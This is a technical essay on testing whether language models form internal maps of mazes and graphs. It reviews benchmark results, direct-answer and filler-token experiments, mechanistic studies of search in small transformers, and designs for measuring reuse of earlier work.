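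The same checks would make maze scores easier to interpret. MazeBench counts an answer as a failure if it stops at the token limit, gives a complete route that passes through a wall, or gives a valid route that isn't on the list of accepted ones. Only the first kind of failure is direct evidence that the model needed more tokens.

### Newer models

Most maze results for models released since May 2026 come from a single reasoning setting. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in October on 50 text mazes of 30 by 30 cells, at high effort and with a limit of 100,000 output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 had each solved none of 200 mazes.

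The newer models used about 11,000 to 14,000 tokens per maze on average, so the limit probably explains few of their failures. Many failures were clerical. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. The most common failure, in 14 to 21 mazes per model, was a route that reached the goal but wasn't the shortest.

A breadth-first search without mistakes can't produce these longer routes, because it first reaches every place by a shortest route. So the models either made errors in a breadth-first search or did something else, such as following one promising path and stopping when it reached the goal. A network that writes no text can also make this mistake. Davis and colleagues trained a small one on the same kind of maze. It solved over 99% of its mazes, and nearly all its wrong answers were routes that were too long.

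In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of mazes and asked which marked points connect to a given point, sometimes after adding or removing a wall. GPT-6 Astra answered 71% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 33% and GPT-5.5 just under 9%, while random guessing would get about 4%. Yet GPT-5.5 had solved 96% of MazeBench's core set. The two tests use different pictures and questions, and perhaps different reasoning settings, so it isn't clear why GPT-5.5 did so much worse on *MindTopo*.

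A larger budget also does little for a model that is missing a fact about the maze. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models explored mazes one move at a time, and some paths depended on switches. Extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes only from 27 to 30 out of 45. In another comparison, Kimi and Qwen used more than 20 times as many tokens as Claude for each new tile they discovered. They explored more of the maze, but each solved only one maze, while Claude solved four. The paper attributes this to the models' failure to work out what a switch does, which they can't learn by reasoning longer if the switch hasn't been flipped.

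### The same route with more dead ends

A model that searches in writing should show a steep rise in accuracy, like GPT-5.5's between no effort and low effort, but such a rise has other possible explanations. The model may need the tokens to copy the picture into text. It may find a route inside its layers and use the text to check it for walls. Or it may make several guesses and keep the best one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that most models gained 15 to 25 percentage points on text mazes when the researchers counted the best of five attempts. Testing larger mazes doesn't separate these explanations, because a larger maze takes more work to copy and usually more work to check and search.

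A more informative test would keep maze size and route length fixed and vary only the number of dead ends. Route length alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long route with no side branches needs no search. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) instead measures difficulty by the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the next step.

In the nine-room building, a breadth-first search from A to I visits all nine rooms to find a route of four moves. Closing the corridor A-D leaves the route unchanged but cuts off D, E, G and H, so the search visits only five rooms. Adding a corridor between E and H keeps the total at eight, so the two prompts are the same length.

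| How the model finds the route | Tokens used | Accuracy under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| It writes out a search from the start | More when A-D is open | Falls sooner when A-D is open |
| It copies the layout, then finds the route in its layers | About the same in both versions | Falls at about the same cap in both versions, when the copy no longer fits |
| It searches in its layers and writes only the route | The same | Doesn't depend on the cap if the answer fits, but may be lower at every cap when A-D is open |
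| It has the finished route ready before the question | The same | The same in both versions, at any cap that leaves room for the answer |

The nine-room building is too small for a real experiment, because the two versions differ by only 40 tokens if listing a room takes ten. In a 20 by 20 building, a 38-move route between opposite corners passes through 39 rooms. With every room connected, a breadth-first search could list up to 400 rooms and use 4,000 tokens. With the side branches closed off, it would list 39 rooms and use 390 tokens. A cap of 2,000 tokens should stop many searches in the connected building and none in the other. Versions with only some branches open would show whether the model writes steadily more as dead ends are added, or just writes more whenever it has a choice to make.

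The location of the dead ends also matters. In the nine-room example, all four extra rooms lie beyond A. A model that searches backwards from I reaches A through F, C and B without entering D. It visits five rooms in both versions, so it appears not to be searching. Dead ends spread along the route would reveal searches from either end.

Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, have already built mazes that suit this test. Their 1,050 mazes have no loops, so every junction on the route has exactly one correct branch. For each maze, they control the number of junctions on the route, the share of dead ends, and the total length of the wrong branches relative to the route's length. They raised the output limit from 2,048 tokens for the smallest mazes to 16,384 for the largest, so that it never cut off a long route. But they combined the three measures into easy, medium and hard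 levels instead of varying one at a time. They also tested older models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B), whose success rate had fallen to almost zero by the time mazes reached 10 by 10 cells. The first error involved a wrong turn at a junction in 59% of failures and a wrong general direction in only 1%.

If a model wrote more when a route had more dead ends, and failed sooner under a cap, that would be good evidence that it worked out the route after receiving the question. It wouldn't show whether the model was searching the prompt or an internal link graph, since both contain the same dead ends. The extra tokens could also come from checking a route, if the model goes back over each junction to rule out the other branches.

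Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a model can search without adjusting how much it writes. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of a model's text with the length of the A\* search for the same maze. The correlation was only 0.197 in one set of mazes and 0.02 in mazes unlike those in training, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rank correlation, which measures only whether harder mazes tend to get longer text, was higher in the first set, at 0.51. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, suggests that text length matches difficulty mainly in mazes close to the training examples, where the model can partly recall a similar search. Larger models can also write less when they have more to work out. In the mazes with switches, Claude wrote a median of 579 tokens after a move that made progress and 234 after a move that changed nothing.

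Accuracy under a cap avoids some of this difficulty, because it doesn't rely on the model to choose a sensible length. However, some models use far more words than others for the same reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six models under caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. How well a model's accuracy held up depended more on how briefly it normally reasons than on how accurate it is without a cap. A wordy model might therefore fail under a cap where a concise one succeeds, even if both carry out the same search. The useful comparison is between two matched mazes for the same model at the same cap.

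## What does a correct answer without written reasoning show?

Researchers use the direct-answer condition, in which a model writes no chain of thought, because it should prevent the model from searching in writing. If the model still gets the route right, the work must have happened inside the network. This suggests, but does not prove, that the network contains a map.

A network can search for a route without writing anything, and stored answers or crude heuristics will get some routes right. Wrong answers are no easier to interpret, because a model may represent the whole layout but have too few layers to follow a long route through it before answering.

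### Search inside the layers

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how one small network searches. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 places and one-way links leading away from a root. The prompt listed the links, then the goal and the root, and the model had to print the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it hadn't seen in training.

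The model mostly works backwards from the goal. For example, suppose every corridor in the nine-room building leads away from A, the root, and the goal is I. The first layer labels each room with the name of the room that leads to it. The second layer finds the link that ends at I and retrieves F. The third retrieves C, and the fourth retrieves B, which is the first move. Each layer after the first climbs one link, so six layers can climb at most five links.

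Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping one layer's attention output between two trees that had the same place at the height where that layer should be working. If the layer supplies only the name of that place, the swap should do no harm, and it did almost none for paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the model uses spare tokens, such as the commas in the list of links, as working memory. At these tokens it traces paths up the tree from other places in parallel, then joins them to the path it has traced from the goal. Replacing the activations at the spare tokens had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four links and very little at five, but it had a considerable effect on longer paths. As a cruder fallback, the model favours a next place that isn't a dead end. The analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, though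 the model had trained on shuffled lists.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found a faster method in another six-layer network (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024). The network had to give only the next place on the way to a goal, in layouts of up to 41 places with one-way links and no loops. Its activations for each place come to hold the set of places reachable from there. At each layer, a place can add to its own set the set held by a place at the edge of that set, so the set's reach can double. Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical construction also doubles its reach at each layer, but this network learned the method from examples. If each room's set started with the rooms one move away, three mergers would be enough to cover the nine-room building. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a related result for networks that write out a depth-first search. Such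 a search requires two layers, and each extra layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before each move.

The trained network looked fewer steps ahead than full doubling would allow. After training on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, it could solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more. It also needed carefully chosen training examples, because random layouts seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A model trained on 883 million random layouts did badly on problems that required looking further. As Saparov and colleagues made the layouts larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the network bigger didn't help.

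Both studies examined tiny networks trained only on routes, so they don't show that a large language model uses either method on a maze in its prompt. There is some evidence that large models reason in stages inside their layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which a model is asked, for example, who the mother of a song's singer is. Early layers identify the singer, and later layers use that result. Such questions take only two or three steps, and the model recalls the facts from training.

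### A printed route is its own scratchpad

Banning a chain of thought doesn't remove written steps if the answer is itself a list of steps. Suppose a model has to give the route from E to I without writing anything first. E has one exit, so the route must start E, D. At D the model can continue to A or to G. If it writes A, the only way onward is through B, C and F to I. A system that guesses at D and otherwise follows the corridors without turning back will therefore get this six-move route right half the time. Writing out the route also helps a system that doesn't guess, because it gets a new forward pass at every room, with one fewer move left to work out.

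In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task where finding the route depends only on choosing the right branch at the start. In their star graph, several branches of equal length leave a central place, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The places have random names and the links are listed in random order, so a model can't reuse the answer to an earlier question. The researchers trained models on 200,000 of these graphs to print the full route from the centre to the goal, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models were right about half the time with two branches and about a fifth of the time with five, which is no better than picking a branch at random and following it to the end.

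To check that the models were doing this, Bachmann and Nagarajan chose the first move for them at random. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, wherever the goal was. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. During training, the model sees the correct earlier moves whenever it has to predict a later one, so it quickly learns to follow links. After that, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first move. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also report models whose accuracy on the first move stays at chance.

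The same kinds of model could solve the task when they learned to print the route backwards. There is only one way to go from the goal, so each printed place makes the next one easy to find. Whether a model appears able to plan can therefore depend on the order in which it prints its answer. Scoring can also mislead, because a marker who gave credit for every move along a real link would have given almost full marks to the models that guessed.

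### Answers with no room for steps

An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for something shorter than the route, such as its first move, its length, or whether any route exists. A model can get a surprising number of these answers right without finding a route.

| Answer format | Example in the nine-room building | Score from guessing | Score from a simple shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full route | E to I: E, D, A, B, C, F, I | 50% on this question, by following corridors and never turning back | |
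| First move | D to I: A | 33% on this question, 47% on average from rooms with a choice of exits | 70%, by entering the room that looks closest to the goal |
| Route length | D to I: 5 | 14%, by picking a number from 1 to 7 | 64%, by counting rows and columns and ignoring walls |
| Reachable or not, with A-D closed | D to I: no | 50% | 56%, by always answering "no" |

First-move questions that start in E, H or I are useless because each of those rooms has only one exit. The other six rooms give 48 questions. A model could use a shortcut on these, always entering the adjoining room closest to the goal, with distance counted in rows and columns and ties broken at random. It would average 70% and be certain to fail only five questions: D to F, D to I, F to G, F to H and G to I. From D, for example, the right move towards I is to A, which is further from I than E or G is. These five questions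 are therefore far more informative than the rest. The shortcut requires the rooms' positions, which a prompt with a drawing or coordinates supplies.

Asking for the route's length is useful because a single-digit answer leaves no room for partial results. However, for 23 of the 36 pairs of rooms, the shortest route is as long as it would be without walls, so only the other 13 pairs show whether the model took the walls into account. A correct length also doesn't show which route the model found, or whether it found one at all.

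To test reachability, an experimenter has to change the building, because every room can be reached from every other and "yes" would always be right. Closing A-D disconnects 20 of the 36 pairs of rooms. The experimenter can then ask about equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. This format needs many questions, because guessing gets ten yes-or-no answers in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with about once in 59,000 for ten first moves from places with three exits.

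None of these formats rules out stored answers. If the building is real, such as a well-known museum, the model may have read that visitors to a certain gallery should start by turning left. New layouts with random names make this unlikely, but they don't remove every bias. From D in the nine-room building, five of the eight possible goals lie beyond A, so a model that always answers "A" is right 63% of the time. A star graph avoids this problem because its branches are equal.

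### How many steps can models manage without writing?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, combined the star graph with the first-move format. A random guess is right once in k times when there are k branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill score of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to none, on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, with 100 questions for each setting.

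| Moves from centre to goal | Skill with no examples in the prompt | Skill with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 7 | −0.03 to 0.22 | Above chance |
| 8 | −0.08 to 0.07 | Not detectably above chance |

Xu and colleagues put GPT-5.4's limit at five moves without examples and seven with them. They count a model as managing a given number of moves if it beats chance on a strict statistical test for at least one number of branches. A model can therefore manage five moves without being reliable, and GPT-5.4 was right 64% of the time with two branches and no examples. At six moves it scored above zero for all five numbers of branches, although no result passed the test. Its skill falls gradually, and a larger test might have put the limit a move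 higher.

On this evidence, a model like GPT-5.4 might find many routes in the nine-room building by searching in its layers, since the longest route is only seven moves. A correct direct answer about such a small building is therefore weak evidence of an internal map. Success at 20 moves, however, could mean that the model combined the links while reading the description, before it reached the question, or that it can search much further than these tests suggest.

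Xu and colleagues also trained models to give the first move, using graphs of one size at a time and feedback only on the final answer. A small transformer learned to handle three-move routes. The much larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned to handle five moves, but did no better than chance when trained on six-move graphs. Yet models trained on five-move graphs could then handle up to eight moves, so their layers could carry out a longer search than they learned from training directly on long routes. Saparov and colleagues' small networks searched further still, probably because their training mixed easy and hard problems, so the networks could learn a short search and then extend it.

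These figures may be out of date for the strongest models. Xu and colleagues think it unlikely that the limit will suddenly disappear, but they tested nothing newer than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also did poorly on MazeBench with reasoning off, though it had to read a picture as well as find a route.

### Extra tokens that carry no steps

A model that writes out no reasoning can still do extra computation before it answers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler tokens, such as rows of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, between a question and its answer. They tested two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither specially trained to reason step by step. On one task, where the prompt gave a chain of equations and each value was needed to compute the next, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from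 18% to 36%.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. Older models had shown no benefit from filler.

Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values from the models' activations. Over the filler dots, these values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but spread across more tokens. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to stretch out a single pass more than it replaces written steps. The models use what they compute over the dots. When the researchers copied the activations over the dots from one equation problem into another, the answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6%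 it became the answer to the other problem.

More computation may not explain the whole gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that different models benefit from different fillers, and noted that inserted tokens also change the positions of other tokens and the pattern of attention.

The wording of an answer to a route question therefore matters. An opening such as "The first room on the shortest route from D to I is" contains no reasoning, but it puts a dozen words between the question and the answer. An experimenter who wants a strictly direct answer should take the first token as the answer.

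Filler dots could also help show when a model works on a problem. Brauer and colleagues found that dots before the question didn't help, but in their tasks the question contained all the information, so the model had nothing to work on until then. A route experiment could put the dots between the list of corridors and the question. Dots there could help the model combine the corridors into a layout, but not search for a goal it hasn't been given yet. If dots helped only after the question, that would suggest a search.

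### What a wrong answer leaves open

A wrong answer can still suggest that a model traced part of the route. When Xu and colleagues tested their trained models on star graphs with longer branches than those in training, many wrong answers named a later place on the correct branch instead of the first one. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were of this kind. The models had apparently traced the route back from the goal and stopped too soon. In the nine-room building, the equivalent would be to answer "B" when asked for the first move from D to I. An accuracy score counts "B" and "G" as equally wrong, although only "B" suggests that the model followed the links.

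Xu and colleagues also trained the models to answer the same kind of question by tracing the route back from the goal in text. After only 20 training updates, the models solved graphs with 20 moves. So they could read and follow the links, but they couldn't follow enough of them in one pass.

Brauer and colleagues saw something similar in the addition task. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum, its activations over the dots often still contained both numbers it needed, so it had retrieved the facts but not added them.

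An experimenter can look for this pattern by asking easier questions about the same building. A model that always correctly names the rooms D opens into but can't give the first move from D to I has access to the links but fails to combine them. If the prompt describes the corridors by compass direction, the experimenter can also ask which direction room I is from room D. A model that had worked out a coordinate map while processing the prompt could answer this in a step or two and still fail to find a route around the walls. Neither result would show whether the model had stored the layout or was looking it up in the prompt.

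### Making sure that no reasoning took place

The reliability of the direct-answer condition depends on how well the experimenter controls what the model writes. Telling a model not to reason is not enough. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote long answers on MazeBench even with its thinking mode off. These cases are easy to spot because the text is visible.

Hidden reasoning is harder to exclude. Xu and colleagues relied on OpenAI's setting for GPT-5.4 to turn it off, but outsiders can't inspect what that setting does. They can check the token count that comes with each answer, which should be tiny for a one-word reply if there was no hidden reasoning. They can also set a very low output limit. If hidden tokens count towards it, a model that reasons first will reach the limit before it answers. Both checks depend on OpenAI counting tokens honestly and completely.

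Researchers have much more control over models with public weights, because they can run the model themselves and see every token. Brauer and colleagues stopped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from thinking before it answered by supplying an empty thinking section in advance. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, the model wrote its own filler, either dots or counting, in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with dots and to 46% with counting, though the output contained no visible reasoning.

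It also helps to include some questions that should be too hard to answer directly, such as star graphs with 20 moves. If a model solves those with reasoning supposedly off, it may be reasoning where the experimenter can't see it, or it may be able to search much deeper internally than GPT-5.4. The experimenter would need to find out which before treating the model's other direct answers as evidence of a map.

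## Does work done on one route carry over to the next question?

Experimenters can test whether work on one route carries over to later questions by asking a model several questions about the same building. These can cover new pairs of start and goal, the same routes in reverse, distances and, if the map holds positions, directions.

A model's answers should also agree with each other. In the nine-room building, the route from E to I takes six moves, so the route back must also take six. Room H is directly south of E, and I is directly east of H, so I must be southeast of E. If the model's answers can't all be true of one building, they don't all come from one accurate layout.

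A model's mistakes can also be evidence that its answers all draw on one record of the corridors. Suppose it misreads the description and takes H and I to be connected. With a single record, it should get exactly seven distances wrong, the seven that an open door between H and I would change, and each wrong answer should be the distance that would be correct if the door were open. Unrelated mistakes would rarely produce this pattern. Asking each question in a new conversation would prevent the model from copying the mistake from an earlier answer. Even then, the pattern wouldn't show whether the model had stored the wrong corridor or misread the same sentence each time.

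Reversed routes are a weaker test than they seem. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities and asked eleven models to write directions for the way back. Software then traced each set of directions on a street map. Directions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the easiest routes, led back to within 20 metres of the start on 14.46% of those routes and 0.57% of the hardest ones. Yet a program with no map could write these directions by reversing the order of the segments, swapping left and right, and reversing the compass directions. The prompt discouraged the models from editing the text this way, which may have lowered their scores.

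A model can also write down a map and then not use it. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) compared models' answers about scenes with the coordinates the same models had given for the objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers agreed with its own coordinates in 82.85% of multiple-choice questions about distance, but in only 28.64% of questions that asked for a number. Part of this gap arises because numerical questions are stricter, since a small error changes a number but often doesn't change which of two distances is longer.

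### An early set of varied questions

Momennejad and colleagues used their 2023 protocol, CogEval, to ask eight models, including GPT-4, many kinds of question about the same six layouts. The layouts ranged from a simple line to dense clusters with few links between them. The researchers described each one as rooms, as people who know each other or as related objects. After asking for the best route, they changed a reward or a door, or added a shortcut or a detour, and asked again.

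On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.21 when the reward changed and it needed a new plan. In the clustered layouts, models made up links, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. When the goal was in a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 attempts at its least random setting, and in at most 10% of attempts at the other settings.

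The same models could correctly list the pairs of connected rooms but failed to combine these links into routes. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models did well on the simpler layouts because the prompts had already spelled out whole routes. All eight models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### One maze in two formats

A more recent study used mazes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells. Each maze came either as a list of links or as a grid of characters. The models had to give only the route, reason step by step before giving it, or give it first and explain it afterwards. For 5 by 5 mazes, with no worked examples in the prompt, the success rates were:

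| Model | Links, route only | Links, reasoning first | Links, explanation afterwards | Grid, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 78% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 74% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 80% | 30% |

In 9 by 9 mazes, with links and reasoning first, Gemini solved 42%, Claude and DeepSeek 24% each, and GPT-5-mini 8%.

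Li and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning has to be drawn out by explicit instructions. But three of the models did about as well when they had to give the route before explaining it. If they kept to that order, the explanation came too late to help. They may have reasoned before giving the route anyway, or the route-only scores may be too low for some other reason. Claude's results suggest that its route-only scores were too low. With links and no reasoning, it solved 28% of the 6 by 6 mazes and none of any other size, and these scores did not change when the prompt included three or five worked examples. A problem with how Claude formatted its routes, or how the researchers marked them, could produce this pattern more easily than a lack of ability. A route counted only if it exactly matched the stored solution, and because the mazes contain loops, an equally short route could be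 marked wrong.

Li and colleagues take the gap between formats as a sign that models rely on tricks specific to one format instead of an abstract understanding of space. The nine-room building shows another possibility. As a grid of characters, with # for walls, it looks like this:

```
.....
.###.
...#.
.###.
...#.
```

The grid needs 25 characters for nine rooms because the walls and openings between rooms take up characters too. In a list, the model can find H's only neighbour by looking for the entry G-H. In the grid, it has to work out which characters are next to each other, including ones on different lines. A model might build the same link graph from either format but make more mistakes building it from the grid.

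Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, distinguish renaming the places in a layout, which leaves the amount of work unchanged, from changing how the prompt lists the links, which can alter it. With a shuffled list, for example, a model may have to search the whole list each time it needs a room's neighbours. A drop in accuracy after a change of format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an internal map. A fairer comparison would use only mazes where the model can name every cell's neighbours in both formats. Newer models may also handle grids better, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on MazeBench.

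### Asking the same question twice

In their second task, Li and colleagues put four questions about one maze in a single prompt. Each asked whether one cell was closer to a second cell than to a third, counting steps through the maze. The fourth question was the same as the first. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the five maze sizes, and two measures of overlap between the explanations for the first and fourth questions. Shared wording is a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words in both. For the other, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated from 0 to 100 how much of the first explanation's information was in the fourth.

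| Model | Correct the first time | Correct when repeated | Shared wording | Rating by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 89% | 0.57 to 0.85 | 90 to 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 77% | 0.52 to 0.89 | 82 to 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 49% | 0.36 to 0.40 | 85 to 88 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 54% | 78% | 0.08 to 0.27 | 87 to 88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly treat each question separately and don't build up knowledge of the maze. Gemini fits this description, since it wrote out a full breadth-first search both times. Claude doesn't fit it, because it often noted that the question was a repeat or referred to its previous analysis, and gave a much shorter answer. Claude's accuracy was the same both times at every maze size, so it probably just reused its first answer. That answer may have been a guess, since Claude was right only about half the time on true-or-false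 questions.

DeepSeek was close to chance on the first three questions (54%, 56% and 51%) but got 78% on the fourth. It can't simply have copied its first answers, or its accuracy would have stayed the same. The prompt asked for "True" or "False" followed by an explanation, so DeepSeek had to give each answer before it wrote out any distances. By the fourth question, the distances it needed may already have been in its explanation of the first. If so, the improvement came from reusing written work, although its fourth explanation was so short that it barely mentioned any distances.

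Similarity between explanations is therefore a poor measure of reuse. A model that repeats a whole search produces very similar text, while one that looks up its earlier result may write almost nothing. The Llama ratings don't help much either, because a full recalculation contains everything the judge was told to look for. Gemini, which recalculated, got higher ratings than Claude, which said it was reusing earlier work.

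A model may also reuse earlier work without showing it in the text. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that transformers trained on navigation tasks tended to store intermediate results in their activations at earlier tokens and use them later.

The sample prompt that Li and colleagues print lists only 23 links for a maze of 25 cells, but connecting 25 cells takes at least 24. No path leads from the first cell in the repeated question to either of the other two, so the question has no right answer. The printed list may simply omit a link, but if the models saw the list in this form, some of the scores mean little.

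### Comparing distances across the maze

The third task used the four corners of a maze and its centre. The first question was whether the top-left corner was closer to the centre than to the top-right corner. The second was whether the bottom-right corner was closer to the centre than to the bottom-left corner. The third was whether the top-right corner was closer to the bottom-left corner than to the centre. The models were told in the prompt that they could reuse earlier work.

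Li and colleagues looked for reuse by comparing accuracy on the third question with average accuracy on the first two. Accuracy on the third was 2.6 percentage points higher for Gemini and 1.6 points higher for Claude, but 2.2 points lower for GPT-5-mini and 2.4 points lower for DeepSeek. With 250 answers to each question, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The design also gives the models little to reuse, because the three questions involve six distances and none comes up twice. A search outwards from the centre would supply three of them, but a model that searches from the corner named in each question has to start again each time. Gemini did sometimes write that it had found something in an earlier search. The low Llama ratings for reuse, at most 23.4 out of 100, may reflect the questions more than the models.

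A model could also do well by ignoring the maze and comparing straight-line distances, which always gives the answers true, true and false. This may be why DeepSeek got 78% on the first question here after scoring close to chance in the other task. In the 9 by 9 mazes, GPT-5-mini got 4% on each of the three questions, when guessing would get about 50%. Its explanations for different questions were also almost word for word the same, so it probably gave no usable answer in most cases.

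### Copying from an earlier search

A model can answer even a well-designed series of questions without an internal map, by rereading the list of corridors each time or copying from its own earlier text.

Suppose a model finds the route from A to I in the nine-room building and is then asked how to get from E to H. The first route is A, B, C, F, I, and the second is E, D, G, H. They share no corridors, so the first route doesn't help with the second. But the breadth-first search that found the first route also recorded "E (from D)", "G (from D)" and "H (from G)". The model can trace E back to D and H back through G to D, then join the two paths. The search from A to I recorded all eight corridors, so its text contains enough information to answer any route question about the building.

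Adding an open door between H and I would reveal this kind of copying. A breadth-first search from A that reaches I through F stops there and never records the door. If the next question is how to get from H to I, the right answer is one move, but the route recorded in the old search takes seven, through G, D, A, B, C and F. A model that gives the seven-move route has probably copied it from the old search, while one that answers with one move must have used the list of corridors or some other record that includes the door.

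### How much does the first question save?

The number of tokens also shows whether earlier work helps. One measure is

savings = 1 − (tokens on the later question / tokens on the same question asked first)

A value of 0 means that the earlier question did not change how much the model wrote, 0.5 means that it halved the amount, and a negative value means that the model wrote more. The example below uses invented numbers for the route from E to H.

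| What comes before the question | Tokens | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the list of corridors | 300 | 0 |
| A to I in the same building | 120 | 0.60 |
| A similar question about a different building | 210 | 0.30 |
| A to I in the same building, with the search deleted | 200 | 0.33 |

In this example, savings are 0.60 when the next question is about the same building and 0.30 when it is about a different one, so half of the savings depends on the building. That half almost disappears when the experimenter deletes the earlier search, so the model relied here on its written search rather than on a lasting internal map.

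The control with a different building matters because models often write less when something else comes first. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five models the same problems alone and after an unrelated problem. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used an average of 12,927 reasoning tokens when the question came alone and 3,334 when it came second. By the formula above, that is a saving of 0.74, although the model had nothing useful to carry over. On olympiad mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more when the problem came second. The effect varies so much that each model needs its own control. Longer conversations shorten the reasoning further, so the control should be about as long as the real conversation.

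A route experiment could reduce this problem by counting only the tokens up to the first complete route and leaving out the checking that follows. Rodionov and colleagues found that the models mostly cut the checking they did after reaching a first answer. On a set of mathematics problems, an earlier unrelated problem shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 36%, but the model reached its first candidate answer only 7% sooner.

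Saving work on later questions is also of little use if the answers get worse. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that models in conversations often answer spatial questions with a rule of thumb instead of working them out. Mistral Small 24B, for instance, gave a short answer because it skipped the calculation, and it put a hotel and a restaurant 1.5 miles apart when the real distance was about 600 metres.

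A lack of savings would not be evidence against a map, because a model that built a full map while reading the description could answer the first question as quickly as later ones. Work on the first question also can't change the activations over a description that came before it, so the model can reuse that work only through later tokens. The savings measure therefore detects reuse of earlier work, while a map made during reading would show up as short, correct answers from the first question onward.

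In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models read the facts of a mathematics problem before any question arrived and write down conclusions that might be useful later. The models then needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared one set of facts, the average cost per question was 2.5 times lower than when each set had one question, counting tokens written after a question as ten times as expensive. By design, these savings come from written notes. In a maze experiment, the experimenter could read such notes to see whether the model writes down links, a grid or finished routes, and could then delete or alter them.

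### Removing what the model could copy

Deleting the earlier search, as in the invented example, removes its text and the activations that went with it. The experimenter can keep the question and the final route so that the conversation still makes sense. The model can search the list of corridors again, so the experiment also needs token counts or a direct-answer condition.

Renaming the rooms makes copying harder but leaves the old search available. After the question about A to I, the experimenter gives the list of corridors again, in a new order and with new room names, and asks for the same E to H route under those names. The model has to work out which room is which before it can use the old search. If the old search then helps no more than it does in the different-building control, the model was probably matching names. If it still helps more, the model may have recognised that the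 two buildings have the same structure.

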